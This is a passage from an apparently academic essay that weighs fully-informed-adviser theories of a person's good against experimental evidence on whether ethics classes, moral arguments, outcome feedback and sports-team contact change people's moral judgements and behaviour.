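Connie Rosati raised two further objections in 1995. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, the first concerns authority. What is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, and she may not care what her fully informed self wants. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends their faults. Her fully informed self must be able to empathize to understand fully how uncomfortable this makes them, but the woman herself may be unable to empathize. Her fully informed self may then want her to be gentler, but she may see no reason to listen, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

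The pie is an easy case for Railton's adviser, who would recommend something else, but empathy is harder. If the adviser takes the woman's indifference as fixed, he will advise her to carry on, and if he wants her to change, he seems to rely on a concern she doesn't share. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers want.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that a person's present motives include her ideals. The blunt woman may wish she were someone who notices when she has hurt others, which would give her a reason to listen. Beaulieu also argues that full information would change her motives in beneficial ways. The first reply works for people who have such ideals, but the woman may be proud of her bluntness. The second needs some standard of benefit, so it risks the same circularity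 as requiring Railton's adviser to be benevolent.

Rosati's second objection is that the adviser may be impossible. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress, whereas choosing liquorice ice cream over peach leaves her tastes as they were. Each life normally takes a certain sort of person to appreciate it fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. If we gave her a character, we would have to choose it, and that choice might determine her advice.

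Norlin observes that Rosati shows that trying to imagine such a being leads to serious problems, but doesn't prove that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. They might not apply to a theory that required only as much as she is capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept such a theory. But under that theory, someone's good would depend partly on what she is able to understand, so a life whose value she could never appreciate might not count as good for her.

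Don Loeb's objections, also from 1995, are more practical. Loeb argues that learning enough to judge every option would take a person many lifetimes. Brandt avoids a similar problem by limiting the relevant information to the science of the day, but Loeb thinks this makes a person's good depend implausibly on the date. On Brandt's version, for example, smoking might have been good for a smoker until researchers published evidence that it damaged the lungs.

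A defender can reply that the judge is an ideal and doesn't need a human lifespan or memory. Loeb answers that a being who could do all this would violate the laws of human psychology, so there is no fact about what she would want. That doesn't seem to follow, since those laws describe how human brains happen to work, and physics may allow other kinds of mind. But the less the judge's mind resembles Ruth's, the harder it is to explain why Ruth should care what the judge wants. It is therefore difficult to answer Loeb's objection without strengthening Rosati's first objection.

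### From a person's good to the treatment of others

All these arguments concern what is good for a person, but deciding how to treat her requires much more. Even if a perfect judge found that the island was the better life for Ruth, her mother might still be wrong to hide the letter offering her a diplomatic post. That depends on whether others may promote Ruth's good without her consent.

Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, distinguishes theories that take people into account by promoting something about them from theories that do so by respecting something about them. He favours promoting, but Bramble reports that he would have us promote whatever a person would want us to promote for her sake if she were informed, not only her well-being. A dying woman might want a nurse to help her finish a long letter to her son even though she would be more comfortable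 resting. A nurse who aimed only at her well-being might have her rest instead.

A moral theory must also give guidance for when people's interests conflict. Many consequentialists would first judge how good each person's life would be and then combine the results. Sobel complains that their critics have mostly attacked the second step and ignored the first. If his 1994 argument succeeds, the first step is also doubtful, and even a utilitarian who knew every consequence might be unable to tell which was best. Comparing Ruth's contentment with a stranger's raises the same problem as comparing her two possible lives. This is less of a problem for theories that forbid breaking a promise regardless of the result, since a person can know he promised Ruth something without experiencing her life.

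Even a judge who had lived everyone's life might not care about anyone else. Sobel calls this possibility the most serious difficulty for his own view, on which a fully informed person who didn't care might have no reason to treat others well. He argues that most of us would want a stranger's suffering to stop if we fully understood it. Bramble thinks that someone who understood it and remained unmoved would be making a mistake. In either case, someone could know what suffering is like without being moved by it, just as a torturer who has been tortured may understand pain better than his victims' doctors do.

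To apply Mary's example to moral competence, one would have to find something morally important that people without a certain experience can't recognize or always give too little weight. Moral failure might be such an experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Cashman and Cushman's suggestion that it can teach people valuable lessons and improve how they act. Someone who has betrayed a friend may know better than others how reasonable betrayal can seem at the time, but most people know it is wrong without having done it.

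## What arguments do to moral views and conduct

People who have never betrayed anyone can still know that betrayal is wrong, presumably because they learned it from others and from thinking about it. It is less clear whether argument and thought could teach the rest of moral competence, and some psychologists doubt that argument changes much. Researchers have tested whether it does in students, voters and professional ethicists.

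### Haidt's model

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually reach moral judgements by quick intuition and then reason more like a lawyer defending a client than a judge seeking the truth. His best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people say at once that this was wrong, citing birth defects or emotional harm. When an interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out, many keep their verdict and admit they can't explain it.

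The example is weaker evidence than it seems. Some people may not believe the story's claim that the siblings came to no harm. And someone who can't state a reason may still be responding to one, as the neonatal nurses were. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene found in 2012 that a strong argument in the siblings' defence made people more accepting than a weak one did, but only when they had to wait two minutes before answering. Time to think seems to have made a difference, though changing their minds about two fictional people required them to give up nothing.

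In Haidt's model, people rarely reason their way out of their own intuitions alone, but they often change their minds when someone else gives a reason that evokes a new intuition, or just when they learn what their friends think. This is more encouraging for Ord and MacAskill's long reflection, which would involve billions of people, than for a solitary thinker.

The model implies that an ethics class will make students better at defending what they already believe but will hardly change what they do. Haidt accepted this consequence in *The Righteous Mind* (2012), predicting that nobody would ever devise an ethics class that made students behave better outside the classroom.

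### A class on eating meat

The best evidence against that prediction comes from a 2020 paper, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups for one week. One group read a ten-page article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, then discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. They could also watch an eleven-minute film that included footage of factory farms. The other group did the same with material on giving to charity. Singer and Cokelet expected the first group to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

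About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed in an anonymous questionnaire that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 food purchases that 495 of the students had made with their campus cards, without telling the students that anyone would examine them. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cut-off meant to exclude most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The effect lasted at least several weeks and showed no sign of fading before the records ended. Only one student clearly seems to have stopped buying meat after the class, so the fall came mostly from many students buying somewhat less.

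Haidt's prediction was therefore too pessimistic, at least for these students. But it is less clear whether the argument changed what they ate. Students who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical bought only slightly less of it than those who didn't. The correlation was 0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students may have acted on a belief they already held, and that others may have found ham less appealing. All the teaching assistants for the meat sections were vegetarians, and some told their students so. The share of students who agreed that eating such meat is unethical ranged from 27% under one assistant to 59% under another.

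Two other results from the same experiment were less encouraging. The researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes. Only 373 students used them, and in each group, 90% of those who did bought something with meat or fish. Students who had read an article by Singer against spending on luxuries were less likely than the others to say they planned to avoid such spending. They may have resented the challenge or realized that Singer counts restaurant meals as luxuries.

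### What the footage added

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the class with 730 students and showed the film in about half of the discussion sections, to separate its effect from that of the reading and discussion. Most of the teaching assistants this time were not vegetarians. At the end of each session, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The researchers had purchase records for only 113 of the students, whom they compared with 226 students who had not taken the class.

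| | Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical (before, after) | Pledged | Purchases containing meat (before, after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class with film | 35%, 51% | 36% | 30%, 21% |
| Class without film | 37%, 56% | 41% | 30%, 25% |
| No class | not asked | not asked | 31%, 30% |

The footage had no detectable effect on opinions or pledges, which surprised the researchers. It may have affected purchases, but 113 students are too few to be sure. The decline in purchases without the film only just reached statistical significance, and among purchases of at least $4.99 the decline was from 50% to 47%, which could easily be chance. If the footage did change what students bought without changing what they believed, vividness would matter more for motivation than for judgement. Brandt relied on vivid information to correct desires, so this would be a problem for him only if the information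 had failed to change them. For a theory that needs only the thinker's verdict, vividness might matter less than its proponents have supposed.

Even in the class without the film, students encountered more than arguments, since they also heard one another's opinions and had a teacher in front of them. The share who pledged ranged from 5% to 79% across sections, and one assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest. Students were also more likely to pledge if their assistant had told them about being vegetarian than if the assistant had told them about eating meat. But meat purchases fell by a similar amount among students whose assistants ate meat, so a vegetarian teacher was not essential. Every student also had the chance to pledge, and making that promise may itself have changed what some of them bought.

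### A lecture that lasted three years

The effect of a class can last much longer than these records could show. In *Eating to Save The Planet*, Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante randomly assigned undergraduate classes to a 50-minute lecture on how food affects the climate and health or to one on an unrelated topic. Afterwards, students who had heard the food lecture became 4.6 percentage points less likely to choose a meal with meat, relative to the others.

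The original researchers found that this effect was still statistically significant at the end of the academic year, although Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe it as having faded by then. The researchers followed the students for longer in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023), which reports reductions of 4.6 points in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third. The reductions probably grew because some students graduated and left the sample, not because the lecture became more persuasive. Among the 145 students who bought meals in all three years, the reduction was fairly steady, at between 7.5 and 9.7 points.

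This is impressive for less than an hour's teaching, but it is poor evidence about moral argument in particular. The lecturer spent about 25 minutes on the climate and 20 on the students' own health, gave them a list of plant-based meals available in the dining halls, and urged them to eat less meat. A student could have eaten less meat only for the sake of her health. We also don't know what kept the change going. The students bought an average of 485 meals each during the study, so those who tried plant-based meals had many chances to find out whether they liked them. The lecture may have started a habit that repeated choices then maintained, which is roughly how Aristotle thought instruction and habit should work together.

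### When people intend to change and don't

Other attempts to persuade people to eat less meat have mostly failed. *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* (Mathur, Peacock et al., 2021) tested a 20-minute documentary about health, the environment and animal welfare, with scenes from factory farms and slaughterhouses. In one experiment, 68% of people who had just watched it said they intended to eat less meat and other animal products, compared with 20% of those who had watched an unrelated talk.

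In another experiment, with different participants, the researchers waited an average of 12 days before inviting people to what looked like a separate survey about food. Those who had seen the documentary reported eating almost exactly as much meat, dairy and eggs as those who had not, with a difference of a third of an ounce a week. This suggests either that people fail to act on such intentions or that many say what they think the researchers want to hear.

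Mathur and colleagues then tried to help people follow through. They recruited volunteers from a register of people interested in nutrition research, asked them questions about each part of the film, and invited them to pledge. A week later, they emailed those who had pledged to remind them of the plan they had chosen. Sixty per cent of the viewers made at least one pledge, but two weeks after the film the researchers still found no clear reduction in what people ate. Only 217 of the 665 participants completed the second survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Both experiments also used self-reports, which are less reliable than purchase records.

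*Changing Hearts and Plates* (Haile, Jalil and colleagues, 2021) used purchase records, so poor measurement cannot explain why its pamphlet had no detectable overall effect on meat eating. The researchers gave 685 students a pamphlet about either the treatment of farmed animals or puppy mills, and then examined about 200,000 of the students' meals. They could rule out a reduction in meat meals of two percentage points or more from the pamphlet about farmed animals. Men initially chose slightly less poultry and fish, and women slightly less beef, but both effects disappeared after two months.

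Interventions to reduce consumption of meat and other animal products have a tiny effect on average. In *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) combined 41 randomized studies with about 87,000 participants in total. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, so a typical person who received an intervention would eat less of these products than roughly 53% of those who received none. For appeals to animal welfare, the average was only 0.03 standard deviations.

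A leaflet that someone takes on the way to lunch is a weak test of argument, so this average does not cancel out the Riverside results. Perhaps the reading and discussion gave students there time to raise objections and hear answers. But the leaflets' failure does show that being moved by an argument against a daily habit is little evidence that someone will change it. The Riverside data also covered only some campus purchases, so they could not show whether students who skipped chicken at lunch ate it at home.

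### Professional ethicists

In a series of studies that Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarize, Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust found that professional ethicists behaved no better than other professors. If the effects of argument accumulated over a career, ethicists should have behaved unusually well. They were no better at answering students' emails, giving to charity, donating blood or staying in touch with their mothers. They were no less likely to steal library books or talk rudely through conference presentations. In 1930s Germany, they had been no less likely than other professors to join the Nazi party. Philosophers were much more likely than professors in other fields to say that eating meat is morally bad, but they reported eating it about as often.

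The same kind of argument can change first-year students and not their teachers. One explanation Schwitzgebel and colleagues offer is that people mostly aim to behave about as well as those around them. A class may change a student's idea of what her peers do, but an ethicist already knows how other professors live. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested instead that ethicists changed when they were undergraduates and have since become harder to change. But many of the professors they were compared with presumably took no ethics courses, so if he is right, the two groups should still differ somewhat.

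These comparisons can't show what ethicists would have been like in another career. Someone might take up ethics because they find it hard to behave well. Many ethicists also work on questions that have little to do with everyday conduct, such as what makes moral statements true. Still, anyone who thinks that more ordinary reflection reliably makes people act better has to explain why the improvement is so hard to see in the people who reflect most.

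In 2012, Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether ethicists judge better than other people, even if they act no better. They varied the order in which people read pairs of moral cases. In one familiar pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people. Someone can save them by diverting it towards one person in one case, and by pushing one person in front of it in the other. Order doesn't change the cases, so a competent judge should presumably give the same verdicts either way. But order affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

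In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case. This did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on these questions, or had held a stable opinion beforehand, were just as susceptible.

This is a problem for reflective equilibrium in particular. If the order in which a person considered the cases influenced both her principles and her judgements about the cases, the two may fit together well, leaving her no sign that anything is wrong. She could check by considering the cases in a different order, but she would first have to suspect an influence, and the philosophers who reported stable opinions apparently did not.

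### Arguments and stories on the doorstep

Arguments may work better when combined with personal experience. In 2016, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported an experiment in Miami in which canvassers spent about ten minutes talking with voters about transgender people. They asked voters to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might feel something similar. Voters became less prejudiced, and the change was still measurable three months later.

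Kalla and Broockman then tested what exchanging stories contributed. In an experiment published in 2020, some canvassers gave voters only arguments for policies such as including unauthorized immigrants in government programmes. Others made the same arguments but also told a story about an immigrant, asked about the voter's own experiences, and listened without criticizing. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The conversations that included stories reduced hostility for at least four months, but only by about 0.08 standard deviations, which is about as small as the average effect on meat-eating. The researchers measured survey answers, not how people treated immigrants.

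An exchange of stories adds to an argument a particular person's life and a memory from the listener's own. It is not practice, because the voter does not act and see what follows, and it differs from lasting contact between groups, since most voters met the canvasser once. Later experiments by Kalla and Broockman suggest that much of the effect comes from hearing about the other person's experience. A thinker with full information would have every such story available, so the result gives no reason to think that reflection must leave these stories out. But a voter who remembers being humiliated at school can connect the immigrant's story to that memory, and it is unclear what a thinker who had never lived among people would use instead.

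### From a classroom to the ideal thinker

Ordinary argument can evidently change many people's opinions on a question and, less often, a simple choice they make every day. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose to study meat eating partly because the choice is so simple. Dishes on a menu are labelled, so a student who has decided to avoid meat can easily see when the decision applies. But someone who resolves to be kinder has to notice, perhaps while thinking about something else, that a friend has gone quiet. None of the meat experiments tested whether argument can teach people to notice such things, which is the skill defenders of premise 2 mostly have in mind.

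The failures are no better as evidence about idealized reflection. The participants had read a pamphlet or watched a film and, unlike the ideal thinker, were busy, hungry and prone to forget. We can't extrapolate from the effect of 50 minutes to the effect of unlimited time, because the effect might grow, level off or go in the wrong direction, as it did with the students who read about luxuries.

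Ethicists come closer to the ideal, with decades of reading and plenty of time to reflect. The gap between what they say and what they do is discouraging for anyone who hopes that reflection alone will supply moral competence. It is less of a problem for Firth and Railton, who only need a thinker to reach the right verdict. If philosophers are right that factory farming is wrong, then reflection has helped them see something that most of their colleagues miss, even if they still eat meat.

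Order effects are harder for Firth and Railton to dismiss. A philosopher who judges the trolley cases differently after seeing them in a different order need not have believed anything false or drawn an invalid inference. To correct her, we would have to know which order gives the better verdict, or how to combine the two verdicts. Firth and Railton can stipulate that the ideal thinker is free of order effects, as he is of every other error, but the stipulation doesn't supply that knowledge. Carlsmith's novel that turns its readers into egoists raises the same difficulty. More time and information won't remove it unless the thinker can already tell which of his responses to trust.

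## What experience does to moral views and conduct

A philosopher who can't tell which of her moral responses to trust might ask how she acquired them. If she is averse to lying because her lies have mostly ended badly, her aversion reflects something about lying, even if she can't say what. Psychologists have worked out in some detail how experience could train responses in this way. Other researchers have tested whether spending time with people changes how we treat them.

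### How outcomes train intuitions

Learning theorists distinguish two ways in which an animal or a machine can learn what to do. In model-free learning, it stores a value for each action and raises or lowers that value when the action turns out better or worse than expected, without recording why. In model-based learning, it learns what leads to what and works out an action's value from the outcomes it expects. For example, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food sometimes keeps pressing when experimenters feed it until it wants no more and then return it to the lever, because pressing has kept its stored value.

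The psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in 2013 that moral judgement relies on both kinds of learning. Someone may think it wrong to push a man in front of a trolley because she has learned to find pushing people aversive, and still think it right to divert the trolley because five deaths are worse than one. In an earlier experiment, Cushman and colleagues had people perform harmless actions that looked violent, such as shooting someone with a fake gun. The participants' blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, and constricted more than when they watched another person do the same thing. They knew that nobody would be hurt, so the aversion seems to attach to the action itself. This aversion is usually useful, but like the rat's pressing, it can continue after the reason for it is gone.

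Peter Railton, who proposed the fully informed adviser, thinks intuitions usually contain more information than this. In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2016) argues that people build detailed models of what actions lead to and what sort of person would perform them. Some of his evidence comes from polls of his own students. In one case, a trolley is about to kill five workers, and you could save them by beckoning to a large man, who would step onto the track and stop the trolley with his body. In another, you could wave the five out of the way, but a sixth worker would see the wave, step onto the track and die. Both cases involve a friendly gesture and one death. Yet 87% of the students would wave and only 42% would beckon. When Railton asked about a friend who had done one of these things, 79% said they would trust the friend less for beckoning, and 13% for waving.

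A learned aversion to the gesture can't explain this difference, because the gestures are nearly the same. Railton suggests that the students had learned, over years of depending on other people, what someone must be like to lure a trusting man to his death. About forty students answered each question, and they had seen the results of earlier polls, so the figures are only suggestive. But if Railton is right, a moral intuition can be evidence in the same way that a neonatal nurse's unease about a baby can.

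Railton also describes findings that blur the contrast between experience and thought. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, its brain replays routes through the maze, including some in directions it never ran, and begins to construct shortcuts it has never taken. His students did something similar when he asked whether a self-driving car should swerve into a wall, killing its rider, to spare five pedestrians. At first 38% said yes. He then asked whose point of view they had imagined, and most realized they had put themselves in the car. When he repeated the question, 57% said yes, and a week later 63% did. They had made better use of what they already knew without learning anything new about cars or accidents, which is what defenders of idealized reflection expect thinking to do.

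Railton concedes that what people learn this way is "hostage to the quality of one's learning environment". His critics give this more weight. Greene (2017) replies that even very sophisticated learning can produce systematically misguided intuitions. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that philosophers still owe reasons for trusting an intuition, however clever the process that produced it. A slave-owner whose neighbours admired how he ran his household had misguided moral intuitions, but there may have been nothing wrong with his ability to learn.

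### Thirteen dilemmas with consequences

Until recently, there was little experimental evidence that people adjust how they make moral decisions after seeing the results. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,328 participants in total. Each participant read 13 dilemmas, many based on historical events, in which a moral rule favoured one choice and a comparison of costs and benefits favoured the other. After each choice, the participant read what happened next.

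In one dilemma, a ferry is sinking and a man frozen with fear is blocking the only ladder. Participants had to decide whether to push him off so that the people below could escape. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two worlds. In the first, cost-benefit reasoning always worked, so if they pushed the man, he died and everyone else got out. In the second, following the rule always worked. If participants pushed the man, they learned that his foot had caught the ladder and brought it down, and that all the remaining passengers had drowned. If they refused, they learned that he had soon fallen off by himself, leaving the ladder clear.

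Maier and colleagues propose that such results teach people about the strategy behind a choice as well as about the choice. One of their models works as follows, with numbers invented for illustration. Suppose Ann values both strategies at 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, so she is equally likely to use either. She weighs costs and benefits, pushes the man, and reads that everyone drowned. She rates this outcome at −80 out of 100, or −0.8. The model then updates the value she gives to cost-benefit reasoning:

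new value = old value + learning rate × (rating − old value)

If her learning rate is 0.3, the new value is 0.2 + 0.3 × (−0.8 − 0.2) = −0.1. The value she gives to following rules stays at 0.2, since she didn't use that strategy. The model turns the two values into a probability:

P(cost-benefit) = e^(τ × −0.1) / (e^(τ × −0.1) + e^(τ × 0.2))

The number τ represents how consistently she chooses the strategy she values more. If τ is 2, the chance that she weighs costs and benefits in the next dilemma falls from 50% to about 35%, even if that dilemma has nothing to do with ferries.

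A different model, in which people keep a tally of successes and failures, fitted most participants better. If Ann starts as though she had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed twice and fail twice, another failure lowers her estimate of its success rate from 2 in 4 to 2 in 5.

People changed how they chose. In the first experiment, the share choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 52% in the first dilemma to 68% in the last when that strategy worked, and fell from 56% to 44% when following rules worked. People's judgements of which actions were morally right changed less than their choices, and the change was not clear in every experiment. The choices were imaginary, however, and in the class on eating meat, students' opinions changed more than their purchases.

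Maier and colleagues varied the question to find out whether people had learned about strategies or only about actions. In eight dilemmas, they asked whether to do what cost-benefit reasoning favoured, such as pushing the man. In the other five, they asked whether to do what a rule favoured, such as resigning from a laboratory that experiments on animals. Someone who had learned only that taking action turns out well would tend to say yes to both kinds of question. Someone who had learned that cost-benefit reasoning turns out well would say yes to pushing the man but no to resigning.

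In the three experiments that compared these explanations, learning about strategies best explained the choices of 86% to 93% of participants when cost-benefit reasoning worked. When rules worked, learning about strategies best explained the choices of only 28% to 42%, and most of the others seemed to have learned about acting and not acting. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because there are many rules, so learning that telling the truth works is little help in a dilemma about killing. The comparison is also fairly crude, since the rival model treated pushing a man and quitting a job as the same behaviour, and people could learn about actions in subtler ways.

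The lessons carried over to other tasks. Participants for whom cost-benefit reasoning had worked were more willing to endorse harming some people to help others on a standard questionnaire, by about half a standard deviation. In the second experiment, participants also divided £200 between two medical charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's decision. One charity promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to develop vaccines faster. It received an average of £97.70 from those for whom cost-benefit reasoning had worked, and £86.73 from the others. In the third experiment, which had twice as many participants, the researchers found no clear difference in average donations across all participants. They found one only among people whose choices suggested they had learned about strategies.

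The fourth experiment tested whether participants were just giving the researchers what they seemed to want. On average two hours later, a different university invited them to an apparently unrelated study. The effects reappeared among strategy learners, so a wish to please the researchers is an unlikely explanation. However, whether participants counted as strategy learners depended on their answers to the dilemmas. People who already favoured the strategy that worked in their world may have been more likely to count as strategy learners, which would exaggerate the effect.

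It is also unclear how much of this learning involves reasoning about outcomes. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, had 130 people face the same dilemma 125 times. They had to send a runaway wagon either towards a city's reservoir or down a closed track where a colleague was working, and 30% of the time a computer error sent it the other way. Suppose someone chooses the reservoir, the error sends the wagon towards the colleague, and he escapes. She will choose the reservoir again if she repeats what worked, but if she reasons about it, she will see that the good result came from the other track.

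People seemed to do some of each. When the computer had worked properly, they repeated their previous choice 90% of the time after a good outcome and 87% after a bad one. After a computer error, the outcome made no difference. These effects are small, and people mostly stuck with their choice whatever happened.

By the definition used here, none of this was practice, because the ferry and its passengers were fictional. Maier and colleagues say that the closest real-world equivalent is learning from stories, such as *Les Misérables*. That makes their results awkward for a defender of premise 2, because if reading about consequences can change how people decide, a thinker with full information could learn the same lessons from the same texts. Much of what participants learned was also a supposed fact about which strategy works better, and a fully informed thinker would already know whether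 it was true.

The experiment also does not show that consequences make people wiser. The researchers decided at random which strategy would work, and some participants still applied what they had learned when they gave money to real charities. The ferry case gave them no evidence about whether infecting volunteers is worth the risk.

### What people notice, and what they count as good

People who notice different things learn different lessons, even from real consequences. *Selective attention can bias moral learning from consequences* (Spiteri and Lieder, 2024) reports six studies in which 8,726 participants imagined running a company with an unexpected profit of $100,000. They could put the money into a pension fund for themselves and their employees, give it to an effective malaria charity, or divide it between the two. On average, they gave a little under 30% to the charity.

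The researchers then told some participants only how much money had gone to each, described the employees' retirement to others, and told a third group how many children the charity had saved and how many more it could have saved. When participants next had $200,000 to divide, those told only the amounts gave 30% to charity, those told about the retirement gave 27%, and those told about the children gave 36%. The company was imaginary, and the third group had received a strong hint about what else their money could have done. Still, people learned to be more or less generous from the same kind of decision, depending on whom they had been thinking about. Spiteri, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Selective attention can bias prosocial learning from consequences*, draw the same conclusion from their experiments.

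Reflection can partly correct this. *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions*, UC Irvine's summary of a talk by Lieder, reports that guiding people through the most significant consequences of a past decision makes their attention less biased and makes them more willing to help strangers. On this evidence, people learn better from experience when they reflect on it, as Annas and Stichter would expect. But the guide must already have some idea of which consequences are significant.

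A more basic objection is that outcomes can teach only someone who already has standards for judging them. Ann lowered her opinion of cost-benefit reasoning because she rated the drownings as bad. A pirate who wanted the ferry's cargo might have rated them differently and learned the opposite. Maier and colleagues used participants' own ratings throughout, and say that this sidesteps the question of how people decide what counts as a good outcome. In *Moral decision making on the fly*, people learned new moral rules from feedback and applied them in cases without feedback, but dropped a learned rule when it conflicted with maximizing utility. They seem to have kept a standard that the feedback had not taught them.

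Some researchers think that experience could teach the standards too. In *A computational theory of learning moral weights*, simulated agents give more weight to a person's welfare if considering that person has brought them better results than expected. Agents in markets that reward cooperation with strangers come to care about strangers, while agents in settings that reward exploitation do not. The simulation reproduces real patterns in how much people in small-scale societies share and how often people in 188 Italian municipalities return lost letters. This is a plausible account of how people become kinder, but it is worrying as an account of how they find out who deserves kindness. The agents learn to care about whoever it benefits them to care about, so a simulated planter would learn not to care about his slaves.

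A defender of practice can answer that people start with some rough standards. A child dislikes pain before anyone gives her a theory of it, and she soon recognizes it in others. She can use these standards to judge outcomes, and may refine them in light of what happens. The objection also applies to idealized reflection, since a thinker with full information but no standards would know all the consequences of each choice and have no reason to prefer any of them. Both methods have to start from some concern for others. They differ in how that concern might grow, and one obvious way is through meeting people.

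### Playing on the same side

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice if they meet as equals, work towards a shared goal and have the support of those in authority. Sports teams satisfy most of these conditions, and researchers can assign players to teams at random.

In a study published in 2020, the political scientist Salma Mousa organized football leagues in northern Iraq for Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. Each team accepted a few extra players. Mousa randomly chose whether these newcomers would be Christians or Muslims, and the teams played together for about two months. Christians with Muslim teammates were about 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award. Six months after the leagues ended, they were about 49 points more likely to be training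 with Muslims.

The effects hardly extended beyond football. Players from mixed teams were not clearly more likely to use a voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city, or to attend a mixed social event, and their general attitudes to Muslims did not change consistently. A Christian who liked his Muslim teammates might still have been afraid to go to Mosul, which the Islamic State had held until 2017, but attending the social event did not require the same courage.

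The economist Matt Lowe's cricket leagues in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh show that contact with other castes can improve or worsen how people treat them, depending on whether they meet as teammates or opponents. Lowe recruited 1,261 young men from different castes and randomly chose 800 to play. He also randomized whether their teams were mixed or single-caste and which opponents they faced. According to his 2021 paper, men with teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines and favoured their own caste less when voting on rewards for other players. They also did better in a trading exercise where it paid to deal with men from other castes. Playing against other castes generally made men less likely to mix and trade with them. Overall, taking part in a league still did more good than harm.

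As of 2019, Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green could find only 27 experiments that had randomly assigned people to contact and measured the results at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by about 0.39 standard deviations, far more than the appeals about meat had reduced consumption. It reduced racial and ethnic prejudice much less than other kinds, such as prejudice against people with disabilities. They also found no studies of racial or ethnic prejudice among adults over 25, although these adults do most of the hiring and renting.

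Contact of this kind is much closer to practice than reading dilemmas is. A player who refuses to pass to a Muslim teammate may lose the match and be criticized for it. Yet Mousa's players seem to have generalized less from two months with real people than Maier and colleagues' participants did from half an hour with imaginary ones. This is probably partly because the studies measured generalization differently, since it is easier to change an answer on a questionnaire than to spend an evening among people one has reason to fear. But the narrow effects also fit Adams's doubts about whether honesty in one kind of situation carries over to another, since a player can learn to treat a Muslim teammate as a friend without learning anything about how to treat Muslims he doesn't know.

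These experiments also don't show that reflection would have failed, because neither Mousa nor Lowe had a group of players spend two months reading and talking about their neighbours instead. Players may have changed partly because they saw that their friends accepted mixed teams, which they could also have found out by asking.

### Experiments in living

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued for "different experiments of living" so that people could test the worth of whole ways of life by trying them. His own upbringing had been such an experiment, since his father raised him to promote happiness as Jeremy Bentham understood it. At twenty, Mill realized that he would not be happy even if all the reforms he hoped for came about at once, and he became depressed. Reading poetry helped him recover. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1991 that this experience gave Mill evidence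 against Bentham's view of the good life, because that view could not explain why he had collapsed or why poetry helped.

Mill discovered the problem through reflection, by asking himself a question, but a clever boy who had only read Bentham might have answered the same question with a yes. John Dewey generalized the idea by treating moral principles as hypotheses, which people test by acting on them and finding out whether they can accept the results, including results they had not thought to look for. This partly answers the objection about standards, because someone who gets exactly what she aimed at and finds it empty has learned something about her aim.

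In a 2014 lecture, Anderson used the British abolition of slavery to argue that societies learn in this way too. Abolitionists had good arguments, but these mostly failed to persuade slavery's defenders. When critics cited the golden rule, for example, some defenders replied that it no more required them to free a slave than it required a judge to free a prisoner who wanted to go home. Anderson attributes this to power rather than stupidity. She thinks power biases moral thinking because people who profit from an arrangement, and never have to answer to those it harms, can always find a reply that satisfies them.

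On her account, people learned more from resistance and experiments with free labour than from argument. Defenders of slavery had often claimed that enslaved people were content, but this became harder to maintain after tens of thousands of them rose up in Jamaica at the end of 1831 and the colonial authorities executed more than 300. Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Defenders had also predicted that freed people would turn to violence and would not work without the whip. The predicted massacres did not happen when about 800,000 people ceased to be slaves in 1834, although most of them had to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

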